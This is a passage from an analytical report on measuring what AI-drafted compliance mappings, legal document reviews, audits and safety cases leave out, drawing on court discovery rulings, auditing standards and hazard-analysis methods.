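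Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the detection rate probably overstates the share of real threats that officers would notice. They still consider it useful for comparing officers, because officers who do better on projected threats also do better in certification tests.

### A test with removed links

For a compliance mapping, a team can plant omissions by removing correct links and errors of commission by adding wrong ones. Suppose it removes 40 of the 2,700 accepted links at random and sends the draft through its normal review. The reviewers notice that 12 are missing, a detection rate of 30%. The exact 95% interval is 17% to 47%, so even this rough test shows that the reviewers probably miss more than half of such omissions.

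The reviewers also find six missing links that nobody removed. At a detection rate of 30%, this suggests that the original draft lacked 6 / 0.30 = 20 links, of which 14 are still missing. Using the interval for the detection rate, the estimate of 20 becomes a range of 13 to 36, and chance variation in the six finds makes the true range wider.

All these figures depend on the removed links being as hard to notice as the real omissions, which is unlikely. The machine had found every removed link, so their evidence was in files it could search and probably used familiar wording. Removing a link may also leave traces, such as a gap in the row numbers or a paragraph that still mentions the test report. If reviewers notice only 10% of real omissions, the six they found imply 60 missing links instead of 20. A fairer test would leave out links that experts had found missing from earlier drafts, much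 as the NASA documents contained real defects that researchers had put back.

The team should report added errors separately, because reviewers who reject 36 of 40 wrong links may still notice only 30% of the omissions.

Planted items can also test the reference reviewer who judges an elusion sample. Suppose the team secretly mixes 60 links known to be good into a sample of 3,000 excluded ones, and the expert accepts 54 of the 60 and none of the others. We can then be 95% confident that the expert recognises at least 81% of such links, so the limit of 1,991 missed links should rise to about 2,450. Each of these two limits has a 5% risk of error, so confidence in the combined result is at least 90%. The correction is too small if the links that the machine missed are harder to recognise than the 60 it found.

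Reviewers who know that a draft contains planted omissions may search harder than usual, so their detection rate would not apply to later drafts with no planted omissions. Airports largely avoid this problem by continually inserting images of fake threats into X-ray scans, and a company could likewise plant a few omissions in every draft. It should not tell reviewers how many, because they may stop searching once they have found that many.

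Planting too many faults can distort the result if the reviewer is a language model. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, found 94% of the vulnerabilities in C files with one each, but only 46% in files with nine.

### Removing the planted faults

A company could end up submitting a planted error to a regulator, because the error is in the compliance mapping itself, unlike the planted bomb at an airport, which exists only on the screen. If only 39 of the 40 removed links were restored, the mapping would still look normal, since an average requirement has six or seven links.

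The safest approach is to plant faults only in a copy. The team locks the original, labels the copy clearly and gives someone outside the review a list of every change made to it. After the review, the team transfers the reviewers' corrections of real faults to the original and discards the copy, so nobody has to remove the planted faults one at a time.

The team should then use software to compare the final document with the locked original and match every difference to a recorded correction. Takamatsu and colleagues report that while volunteers were tidying the Riemann proof, a change meant to delete an unused duplicate also removed five other items by mistake. Nothing else in the proof used them, so the proof still compiled, and only a comparison of the files before and after the change would have revealed the error.

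The team also has to check anything people produced from the copy during the review, such as summaries, exported tables and totals. The copy must stay out of the folders that the drafting system searches. Otherwise, the system may retrieve a planted false link and cite it as evidence in the next draft.

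## What courts have required parties to measure and disclose

A company that uses AI to draft a safety document can usually decide whether to test the draft for omissions, but in a lawsuit, one side can ask a judge to make the other test its document search for omissions. American judges have ruled on several of these requests since 2024, including one in a case where a party used a language model to select the documents it handed over. The rulings differ on how much one side may learn about what the other side's search missed.

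During discovery, a stage before civil trials in the United States, each side has to give the other the relevant documents it requests. The party that holds the files also searches them, and its opponent receives the results but can't see what the search left out. A reviewer who reads only a machine's proposals is in a similar position.

The opposing party relies partly on the lawyer's signature, which Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires on a discovery response. *Order Resolving Outstanding ESI Protocol Disputes* (Cisneros, 2024; ESI means electronically stored information) quotes the rule's official notes, under which the signature certifies a "reasonable effort to assure that the client has provided all" the relevant documents available. Because the signature certifies effort, the lawyer can sign honestly even if documents are missing. Similarly, a committee member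 signs a British defence safety report within the limits of their own knowledge.

Three opinions by Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, settled that a reasonable effort can include software. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Peck became the first judge to approve technology-assisted review (TAR), and wrote that lawyers "no longer have to worry about being the 'first' or 'guinea pig'". DLA Piper (2026), the law firm Peck later joined, summarises the conditions as a reasonable process, quality control and proportionality (keeping the cost in line with what the case needs). *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) and *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016) followed. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the three opinions made TAR acceptable, then routine, and then a choice for the party whose files are being reviewed.

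### Orders to look beyond the excluded pool

In litigation over alleged sexual assaults on passengers, Uber planned to use active-learning software and to decide for itself whether the results were good enough. *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, required Uber to disclose its estimates of recall and prevalence and the numbers behind them. The validation sample covered accepted, rejected and unread documents, the same three groups as in the Broiler Chicken protocol. The plaintiffs' reviewers could also judge the non-privileged documents in the sample without seeing how Uber had marked them.

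Uber objected that this was too much transparency. The court replied that Uber had to certify its production under Rule 26(g), so it was appropriate for Uber to show the plaintiffs that it had made a reasonable inquiry into completeness. For the same reason, the court told both sides to discuss randomly sampling the entire collection, including files that search terms had removed before the software review. This would measure end-to-end recall, although the order left the details to the parties.

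The plaintiffs wanted the parties to discuss further searching if the estimate fell below 80%. The court kept that threshold but added that a review could be adequate below 70% or inadequate at 75%, depending on how many documents it missed and what they contained. The court also rejected some of the plaintiffs' demands. For example, it agreed with Uber and its expert, Maura Grossman, that this kind of software did not need a training set that both sides had reviewed.

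A month later, Judge Lisa Cisneros addressed missing files that no recall estimate would have explained. Uber's emails often linked to files in Google Drive instead of attaching them, and Uber could not always retrieve those files. Cisneros required Uber to list the missing ones in a field called "Missing Google Drive Attachments", and to mark files that had changed since someone sent the link. The list works like a gap marker but doesn't depend on a template, because the link in the email shows that a file should exist. It would not include missing files that no email links to.

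In a case over insulin prices, a New Jersey judge ordered one defendant to validate its document review with a sample from the full collection that the software worked on, following the Broiler Chicken method. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that the defendant, Express Scripts, had wanted to use an "elusion set" that left out documents that had been through quality control. Judge Rukhsanah Singh thought that leaving them out could make the results "opaque and potentially unreliable".

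Express Scripts won on other points. Singh accepted its promise to aim for a recall of at least 70%, did not fix a stopping point in advance, and considered it too early to make the company reveal which group each sampled document came from. Without that information, an opponent who sees the missed documents can't calculate recall from them.

Parties sometimes agree on similar tests without a ruling. In July 2026, the two sides in an antitrust case against the healthcare company Zelis and several insurers submitted a plan to the court with their *Joint Progress Report* (2026). An expert would judge 400 accepted documents, 400 rejected ones and 1,200 that the software had excluded, without knowing which group each came from. A recall estimate of at least 70% would create a presumption that the review was good enough, though both sides would still consider whether the missed documents were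 new and important. If the estimate were lower, the party would search further and repeat the test.

This plan sets a pass mark, which the Broiler Chicken order does not, so each repeated test is another chance to pass by luck. The plan leaves out documents that the search terms missed, as the order does, but it requires both sides to discuss new terms if other documents show that the old ones are failing.

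### When a language model makes the final decision

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn Premium accuse the company of overcharging them through an unlawful monopoly. LinkedIn planned to run 25 search strings over the files of 19 people and give the resulting 204,444 documents to Relativity aiR, the product that Redgrave tested. ComplexDiscovery reports that LinkedIn gave the software no human-labeled documents to learn from. The software's relevance decisions were final, and people checked samples from each category.

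The plaintiffs asked Judge Laurel Beeler to stop LinkedIn from narrowing the files with search strings and to make it run aiR on everything the 19 people held. They also asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the software's decisions. Beeler refused all of these requests in an order signed on 30 June 2026.

Beeler noted that other courts had allowed parties to narrow a collection with search strings and that the plaintiffs had not shown that any particular string was too narrow. Two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so having aiR read everything would have been expensive. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days and said they could return to court if they did not agree.

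*Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes two reasons Beeler gave for refusing the figures. First, an earlier order in the case required a party only to disclose that it planned to use technology-assisted review to filter out irrelevant documents, and LinkedIn had done so. Second, she treated the request as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched. Courts disfavour such inquiries and require evidence of a "specific deficiency", not "mere speculation". The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents in the review. Burges Salmon's *AI-assisted disclosure* traces the requirement to show a specific deficiency to *Taylor v. Google*, a 2024 ruling from the same district.

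Peck and a colleague at DLA Piper call *Schulte* the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for the final decision on relevance, which is true in a limited sense. ComplexDiscovery points out that the plaintiffs never challenged this part of LinkedIn's plan, so Beeler did not have to decide whether the software was accurate enough, and her order does not bind other courts. Toal and colleagues argue that the sampling and validation around the tool made its use defensible. But the plaintiffs learned only that LinkedIn was taking samples, and the ruling did not entitle them to see the results.

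Even the elusion estimate would have given them less information than they needed, because it would have covered only the 204,444 documents that matched the search strings and left out any relevant email that didn't.

A week after *Schulte*, Judge Robert Illman of the same district entered an order requiring far more disclosure in *James v. Cerebras*, a class action over the use of copyrighted works to train AI models. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists the terms. A party that uses AI to review documents must identify the model and its version, disclose every prompt, and report any change to a prompt within three business days. It must explain how it narrowed the collection beforehand, list the file types the AI can't process, and say how it will review them instead. It must also sample the documents the AI excluded,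 with a margin of error of two percentage points, and both sides expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%.

Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) presents the two orders as a split between judges over whether generative AI is a form of TAR or needs its own rules. This overstates the split, because the parties in *Cerebras* had agreed on the terms and Illman did not have to choose between competing positions. The paper's practical advice is sounder. It recommends negotiating disclosure at the start of a case because a judge might not order it later.

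The 3% figure also promises less than it seems to. Suppose a collection has 200,000 documents and everything the AI selects is relevant. The recall that a 3% elusion rate implies depends on how much the AI selected:

| Documents selected | Relevant documents missed at 3% elusion | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 4,800 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 5,700 | 64% |
| 2,000 | 5,940 | 25% |

A party that wants to know how much is missing should ask for recall, or at least for the numbers needed to calculate it.

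In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), an earlier case before Illman, the parties disagreed about whether to judge a search by recall or by elusion, according to the law firm Sidley. They also disagreed about how precise the estimate should be. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, which requires a sample of about 3,400 documents. The defendants proposed 95% and five points, which requires about 385.

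### Proving a gap before testing for one

The rule in *Schulte* is somewhat circular. A party has to identify a gap before it can obtain the figures that would show whether there is one, and as ComplexDiscovery observes, only the other side has the data to measure elusion. As with the two identical mappings, the documents LinkedIn hands over could be the same whether aiR missed ten relevant documents or ten thousand, but here the party that needs the answer can't draw the sample.

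The parties in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* had argued over the same point. The defendants offered to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs "reasonably" believed that certain categories of documents were missing from the production. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of everything the search had excluded, whether or not they suspected a gap.

Parties can meet the requirement because evidence of a gap can come from outside the review. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing the documents with other sources, looking for people whose files are absent and recording where email threads break off. In the *Deal Genius* case, one new search term turned up 28 relevant documents that the first search had missed. But these methods only find omissions that leave a trace elsewhere, so they would not reveal a missing email if it was the only record of a decision and nobody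 replied to it or mentioned it.

There are still good reasons for the rule. Every large review misses something, so if a general worry were enough to justify an audit, either side could demand one in almost any case. Such audits cost money and may reveal nothing about the dispute. The party that holds the files usually knows them best, and its lawyer has already certified the search. Requiring disclosure could also discourage careful measurement, because a party that must hand over a poor recall estimate may prefer not to calculate one.

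These arguments are strongest against a demand for new work. They are weaker where a party is already sampling its own review, as LinkedIn was, because reporting the results would take little extra effort. Even a new test can be small. The 2,000 documents in the Zelis plan would be about 1% of those LinkedIn gave to aiR. The worry about discouraging measurement is a reason to agree on the test before the review starts, when neither side knows what the result will be.

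Two days after Beeler signed her order, another judge in the same district handled an opponent's doubts differently. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) quotes the ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber* at length. The commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency, expected Uber to produce only about 72,000 documents and called this "a shockingly low figure". Uber replied that the estimate left out Slack messages and that the likely total was 156,000.

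Uber's reviewers had marked as relevant about 10% of the documents they read. Uber said the rate was low because its search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers were defining relevance too narrowly. Judge Thomas Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data". He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents from those its reviewers had marked not relevant in the first set used to train the software.

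Uber argued that its training documents were work product, meaning a lawyer's protected preparation for a case. Hixson answered that if marking a document as irrelevant made it work product, marking one as relevant would too, and nobody would ever have to produce anything. That reasoning may not apply to prompts, which lawyers write themselves. eDiscovery Today expressed surprise that the parties in *Cerebras* agreed to share their prompts.

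A sample of 300 can be quite informative here because relevant documents are fairly common. Out of every 100 documents, the reviewers accept 10 and reject 90. If 5% of the rejections are wrong, they miss 4.5 relevant documents for every 10 they find, a recall of 69%, and the sample would contain about 15 of these mistakes. If the FTC finds none, at most about 1% of the rejections are wrong, and the reviewers' recall is at least 92%. (Both figures assume that the accepted documents are relevant.)

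But the sample tests only Uber's reviewers. It does not come from the excluded pool, so it cannot be used to estimate what the software missed after training or what the search terms removed before that. Hixson also refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, because the deadline for producing the documents was 11 days away.

The two rulings can be reconciled. The FTC had a specific theory about how Uber's review might be failing, a figure that fitted the theory, and a small test that could check it, while the plaintiffs in *Schulte* had only the size of the review. Hixson treated an unexplained figure as reason enough to look, without requiring the FTC to prove that relevant documents were missing. That seems a better standard than requiring such proof, because the opposing party can meet it without already having the missing documents.

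### How far the analogy with safety documents goes

The methods used to measure completeness in legal discovery suit compliance mappings well, because both deal with files that already exist. They don't work for finding missing hazards, since a sample of documents can't include a hazard that no one has written down.

Even where the methods used in lawsuits apply, the sample sizes do not. In the compliance example, reviewers could check 1,200 excluded links, the sample size in the Zelis plan, and find no good ones, yet recall could still be as low as 35%. This is because good links are much rarer in that example than relevant documents usually are in a lawsuit.

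A legal opponent also has a strong reason to look for omissions, and can question witnesses, hire an expert and go to a judge. Few people who review a safety case have that motive or those powers. The contractor and the project both want approval, and there may be no independent auditor. A patient who depends on an infusion pump doesn't see its safety case. A company can partly make up for this by paying someone from outside the project to find what is missing and letting that person choose the sample.

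The tolerance of 70% to 80% recall is the most dangerous part of court practice to borrow. Grossman and Cormack explained that it partly reflects how often lawyers disagree about relevance. It also suits collections in which many documents repeat the same facts. Suppose 1,000 documents are relevant, of which 990 concern the same meeting and the other ten each record a different fact. A review that finds only the 990 has 99% recall but misses ten of the 11 things worth knowing. Missing those ten may not change the outcome of a lawsuit, but if they were hazards, any one of them could kill someone.

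Courts recognise that documents differ in importance, which is why the Uber order and the Zelis plan cover the nature of the missed documents as well as their number. The same principle applies to checking AI-drafted work, but a random sample can show the importance only of the documents it includes. If the excluded pool held 160,000 documents, a sample of 1,200 would have less than a 1% chance of containing any particular one, and about a 7% chance of containing at least one of ten. Finding rare and serious omissions therefore requires a targeted search by someone who knows where they are likely to be, as well as the random sample.

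Some of the disclosures in these cases would be useful in safety work and take little effort to provide. The *Cerebras* terms would give a regulator the model, the prompts, every later change to them and a list of the files that the software could not read. The Uber orders add the raw numbers behind each estimate and a list of files that other documents mention but nobody could retrieve. A reviewer could use each of these to decide where to search, though none establishes that a document is complete.

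The rule in *Schulte* about who must show a deficiency should not apply when a regulator is deciding whether to approve a product such as a reactor or a medical device. The rule protects a party from an opponent who may want to run up its costs. An applicant for approval claims that its product is acceptably safe, which is a stronger claim than a lawyer makes by certifying reasonable effort. If the applicant offers no evidence about what its drafting system left out, the regulator has good reason to ask for some before approving the product, even if no one has found a gap.

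## How auditors test for completeness

Financial auditors routinely look for omissions in records that someone else wrote. A company that wants to look healthier than it is may leave debts out of its accounts, and an auditor who checks only the listed debts won't find the missing ones. Auditors deal with this by choosing where each test starts.

### The direction of a test

Auditors check that recorded sales are real by taking entries from the books and looking for the order, shipping document or payment behind each one. This is called vouching. It can't reveal sales that are missing from the books, so auditors also take shipping documents and look for the matching entries, which is called tracing.

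The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and calls for a sample from a source that includes them. To find unrecorded debts to suppliers, for example, an auditor can sample payments made after the end of the year. If the company paid in January for goods it received in December, the debt belongs in December's accounts. The payment left a record even if the company left the bill out of its books. This test would miss a bill that the company still hasn't paid.

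Checking more of the recorded items would not help an auditor find missing ones. The standard uses the term "nonsampling risk" for errors that can remain even after an auditor has examined every item. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts listed in the books can't be relied on to reveal unlisted debts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point about a machine's proposals in their proof.

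The PCAOB's standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, treats existence and completeness as separate claims. A company that publishes accounts implies that the recorded transactions happened and that none are missing. The relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to find overstatement or understatement, so strong evidence that every entry is real may be no evidence that the list is complete.

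### Starting outside the draft

A reviewer who accepts or rejects the links that a drafting system proposes is vouching, which in auditing means checking recorded items against their supporting evidence. To test a compliance mapping for omissions, the reviewer has to start from records that the system did not produce.

One such record is the published text of the standard. A drafting system may extract its own list of requirements from that text. If it extracts only 396 of the 400, every requirement on its list could have evidence while the other four are missing.

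System inventories need a similar check. Suppose a company's inventory lists 100 databases, all of which exist, and the latest bill from its cloud supplier lists those 100 and another 20. Vouching would find no errors. Tracing from the bill would show that the inventory's recall is at most 100 / 120, or 83%. Recall could be lower, because the bill leaves out databases on the company's own machines. If there are 30 of those and the inventory omits them all, recall is 67%.

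The auditor could discover the problem without checking the whole bill. A random sample of 30 of its 120 databases would include at least one of the missing 20 more than 99% of the time. A sample this small is enough because, unlike the links in an excluded pool, every database on the bill belongs in the inventory. But sampling the bill cannot reveal missing databases that the supplier doesn't charge for, and it does not test whether the mapping links each database to the right requirements.

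Incident logs can reveal another kind of omission, which is evidence that a requirement was not met. Suppose the log records that someone used a former employee's dormant account to enter a database. The reviewer looks up the requirement on dormant accounts in the draft and finds a policy and a clean test result, but no mention of the break-in. The drafting system may have searched only for evidence that the company met the requirement. *AS 1105* defines audit evidence to include information that contradicts management's claims, so an auditor would also want to see the incident. The log is incomplete too, since it contains only incidents that somebody noticed.

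Auditors may pick suspicious items to examine, but under *AS 1105* they can't project the results to the whole population. For that they need a representative sample. Under *AS 2315*, auditors who can't find the documents for a sampled item consider whether counting it as an error would change their conclusion, and look for other evidence if it would. Dropping such items would be a serious mistake in a test for omissions, because an item with no paperwork may be what the test is meant to find.

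### Evidence from the company and its software

The PCAOB's rules govern audits of financial statements and the controls behind them, so they don't bind auditors of security mappings or safety cases. They are still a useful model, because financial auditors have to rely heavily on records produced by the company they audit.

*AS 1105* requires an auditor who uses a company's records to test their accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over both. In 17% of the deficiencies that PCAOB staff identified in the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, auditors had not sufficiently tested the accuracy and completeness of company information or other data, or the controls over them.

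By the same logic, a mapping drafted by the company's software is a company record and needs the same tests. Testing the controls will not be enough if the only control is a person who accepts or rejects each proposal. A control over completeness would be, for example, a monthly comparison of the inventory with the cloud bill.

In 2024 the PCAOB amended its rules to deal with software that analyses electronic records. It said it wanted to make auditors who use such analysis less likely to sign a report without enough evidence. The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. One of them covers electronic files that a company receives from outside and passes to the auditor, as it might with the cloud bill. The auditor must find out where the file came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company changed it or the controls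 over its handling.

This matters for completeness because someone could delete 20 rows from a spreadsheet without leaving a visible gap. *AS 1105* treats evidence that an auditor obtains directly as generally more reliable, so it would be better for the auditor to get the bill from the supplier. The bill also has to be detailed enough, because an auditor could not use one total for all databases to identify which were missing. The amendments emphasize the level of detail in evidence, according to the Federal Register order approving them.

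Most other countries' rules draw on the International Standards on Auditing. The standard on sampling, as quoted by Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), defines a population as the data from which the auditor draws a sample and about which the auditor wants to reach a conclusion. Australia's version, from its Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), requires every item in the population to have a chance of selection. A sample of the finished mapping doesn't meet this requirement, because links that the AI never proposed have no chance of being selected.

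In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) proposed changes to its evidence rules, which the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) summarises. Auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, not just consider it, and obtain evidence that the information is reliable. The draft lists completeness as one of five attributes of reliability, along with accuracy, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which attributes matter, but would still have to consider accuracy and completeness for information the company produced.

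Another proposed change could make omissions harder to catch. At present, auditors must directly test every material type of transaction and account balance, however low they judge the risk. The IAASB wants to remove this requirement and have auditors rely more on their assessment of the risks. Under the existing rule, an auditor who overlooks a risk in an account still has to test that account. This protection would become more valuable if auditors used AI to draft their lists of risks. In exchange, the IAASB proposes that auditors stand back at the end and evaluate whether they have enough evidence, but this would help with an overlooked risk only if they think of it then.

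The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December 2026. The IAASB aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027, and they would take effect about 18 months later.

### What regulators advise on generative AI

Britain's FRC gives the most detailed advice on omissions. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists them among five kinds of faulty output from language models, along with fabrications, distortions, poor reasoning and inconsistencies. It suggests that a reviewer may need to form an independent view before accepting a draft. If AI has listed the risks of error in a company's accounts, for example, the auditor might identify risks separately and compare the two lists.

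The FRC works through two invented examples that treat omissions differently. In one, an audit firm uses a language model to summarise a client's board minutes. The firm requires the auditor to read the minutes as well, because it doubts that current models are consistent enough to justify a lighter review. Reading the minutes does test for omissions, but the summary is meant to focus that reading. The screening experiments suggest that an auditor who reads the summary first may find it harder to notice what the summary left out.

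In the other example, the software reads a client's contracts, gives each a risk score and selects those above a threshold for the auditor to test. Nobody reviews the individual scores. The auditor checks whether the selection fits what the team knows about the client, and watches for signs of a wider problem while testing the selected contracts. The firm relies mainly on tests it ran before releasing the software. The FRC considers those tests a good guide to how the software will perform in use.

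That may be true if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the tests. If the client's contracts use unfamiliar wording, the software could give risky contracts low scores, and the team might not notice this from the selected contracts. The team could check by drawing an elusion sample from the contracts below the threshold.

Elsewhere, regulators have mostly explained how existing rules apply to AI. South Africa's audit regulator did so in October 2025, according to Acts Online's *IRBA Issues Staff Audit Practice Alert 11 on GenAI and Emerging Technologies* (2025). *International News* (2026), from Singapore's accountancy body ISCA, reports that the IAASB published the first of four guides on AI tools on 11 November 2026. The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* schedules the other three for 2027 and states that the series adds no requirements. In the United States,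 CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* notes that the PCAOB's amendments do not specifically cover AI. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, reported in mid-2026 that the PCAOB had issued no AI-specific standard or staff guidance.

### Fabrications and omissions in signed reports

In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The firm's own review missed these errors, and an outside academic found them by looking up the references. A corrected version fixed the references and disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Checking whether the report had also left out relevant research would have required a separate search.

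Contested allegations from 2026 involve both kinds of error. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies obtain security certificates and reports, including SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses a service provider's controls. In *Delve*, the anonymous author deepdelver (2026) accused the company of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks. The author also alleged that Delve skipped major requirements while telling clients they were 100% compliant.

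These are allegations, not findings by a court or regulator. Delve disputes them and attributes the similarity of its clients' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could well explain repeated wording, but not evidence of events that never happened. However, similar reports do not prove that anyone invented evidence.

An investigator would need a different test for each allegation. To check for fake evidence, they could, for example, take a record of a security meeting and look for the calendar entry and the attendees. To check for skipped requirements, they would go through the framework's text and look for each requirement in the client's report. A report whose evidence is all real could still omit requirements. A claim of 100% compliance would also be misleading if Delve had calculated it only from the requirements it included.

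### Responsibility and independence

An auditor who signs a report remains answerable for it, even if software drafted it. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, stresses in *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* that under auditing standards "the human auditor is always accountable". The company that commissioned the report may also face consequences. IANS, a security research firm, warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies could face liability and regulatory trouble if certifications they relied on prove flawed.

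Independence becomes a problem when the same software drafts the company's evidence and the auditor's report. If the software's list of requirements omits the one on dormant accounts, the company is never asked for an account inventory, and the draft report contains no test of one. Comparing the evidence with the report would not reveal the omission, because it affects both. An auditor with no financial ties to the company or the software supplier could still miss it and sign the report in good faith.

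An auditor therefore needs more than financial independence. Accountants' ethics codes recognise a "self-review threat" when auditors assess their own work, and shared software creates a similar risk. To avoid it, an auditor can write a list of requirements and tests from the standard's text before opening the software. The auditor should also get some evidence directly from its source, choose the samples, and write the conclusion without starting from the software's draft. These steps may not be enough if the supplier also chooses or pays the auditor, because the auditor then has a reason to keep the supplier happy.

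### Audits of frontier AI developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers of advanced AI to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York do not require independent audits.

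The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also cover the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then publishes a copy, with redactions where the law allows them.

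The Act sets no specific test for completeness. It requires the developer to publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, such as how it assesses catastrophic risks and secures its models. An auditor can easily check that all ten are there, but a developer could cover every topic and still overlook a serious risk. The Act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", without naming any. If auditors take these to include the principles in *AS 2315*, they will have to look beyond the developer's own documents for omissions.

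Auditors could test for completeness using existing records. The Act requires developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. An auditor could start from the computer logs from the safety tests, list every test and look for each one in the assessments behind the summary. If the logs show 40 tests and the assessments include only 30, the developer has to explain the other ten. Records of computing use could also reveal a model with no published report, although the auditor would have to check whether the developer had released it. The Act does not specify whether raw logs count as "reasonably necessary" materials, and it lets developers restrict copying and note-taking, which could make such comparisons difficult.

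Incident reports are a more obvious gap. The annual audit covers only the Act's section on safety frameworks and related disclosures, and the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in another section. The auditor would examine how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must cover that, but would not have to test whether the developer reported every one. Yet the Act also lets developers comply by following a designated federal law instead, and such a law would have to require audits of incident reporting.

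## Safety cases, where no complete list of hazards exists

No outside record includes every hazard, so an engineer cannot check a hazard list for completeness the way an auditor can check an inventory against the cloud supplier's bill. This rules out most of the measurements that work for compliance mappings.

Calculating recall requires knowing how many items a complete list would contain. Nobody knows that number for the hazards of an infusion pump, and it depends on how finely the engineers divide them. Suppose experts settle on ten hazards and a draft contains nine, a recall of 90%. If the experts then split the missing hazard, a failed alarm, into six separate causes, the total rises to 15 and recall falls to 60%, although neither the draft nor the pump has changed.

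An elusion sample needs a list to draw from, and nobody can list every hazard that a draft might have included. A team could ask a language model for 10,000 more ways the pump might hurt someone and review 300 of them at random. If all 300 were irrelevant, the team would learn that at most about 1% of the model's suggestions are relevant. But the sample could not include a hazard that the model never suggested.

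### A small safety argument

A short invented argument for the pump shows where the difficulty lies:

1. The top claim is that the pump is acceptably safe for adults on a staffed hospital ward.
2. The team divides this claim by hazard. The pump could give too much of the drug after a wrong entry, give too little because the line blocks, or stop because the battery fails. The team claims to have controlled each hazard.
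3. For the blocked line, the team claims that the alarm sounds early enough for a nurse to restore the flow before the patient comes to harm.
4. The evidence is a set of 200 bench tests in which the alarm always sounded within 30 seconds.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes claims about "something measured" from claims about "something useful". The tests measured 30 seconds, but the useful claim, that the patient will be all right, also requires a nurse within earshot and a drug that the patient can do without for that long.

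Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and challenging safety cases, requires the claims at each step to prove the claim above them, as far as ordinary language allows. Step 2 fails this test as it stands, because a fourth hazard could make the pump unsafe even if the team has controlled the other three. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a "side-claim" that the team has identified all the hazards and considered them singly and in combination.

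| Part of the argument | List to check it against | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Required topics | The standard or the regulator's template | A hazard with no heading in the template |
| Components | The pump's parts list | Harm that occurs when every part works as designed |
| Known incidents | Complaints and accident reports | Harm that has not happened yet or that nobody reported |
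| Evidence for each hazard | The team's own hazard list | Any hazard that is not on that list |
| The side-claim that the team found every hazard | None | Unknown |
| The step from alarm tests to patient safety | None | Unknown |

The first four checks take little effort and can reveal omissions, such as a battery that nobody analysed. The side-claim is much harder to support, partly because hazards can combine. Twenty hazards form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a complete list of single hazards would leave many combinations to examine.

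### Structured hazard analysis

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the side-claim with evidence that the team diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This evidence describes how the team searched, and a reader has to infer that they found every important hazard.

One such method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions as well as by broken parts. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could cause them, and the people and devices that control the system. For each control action, they ask what happens if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. Asking about timing leads directly to the pump's late alarm, and would also have revealed the late predictions missing from the hand-written Baidu case.

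*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns these questions into a form. The software creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and question, in which a language model must either describe an unsafe action or explain why none applies. Ten control actions produce 40 slots, so anyone can see whether the model left one blank.

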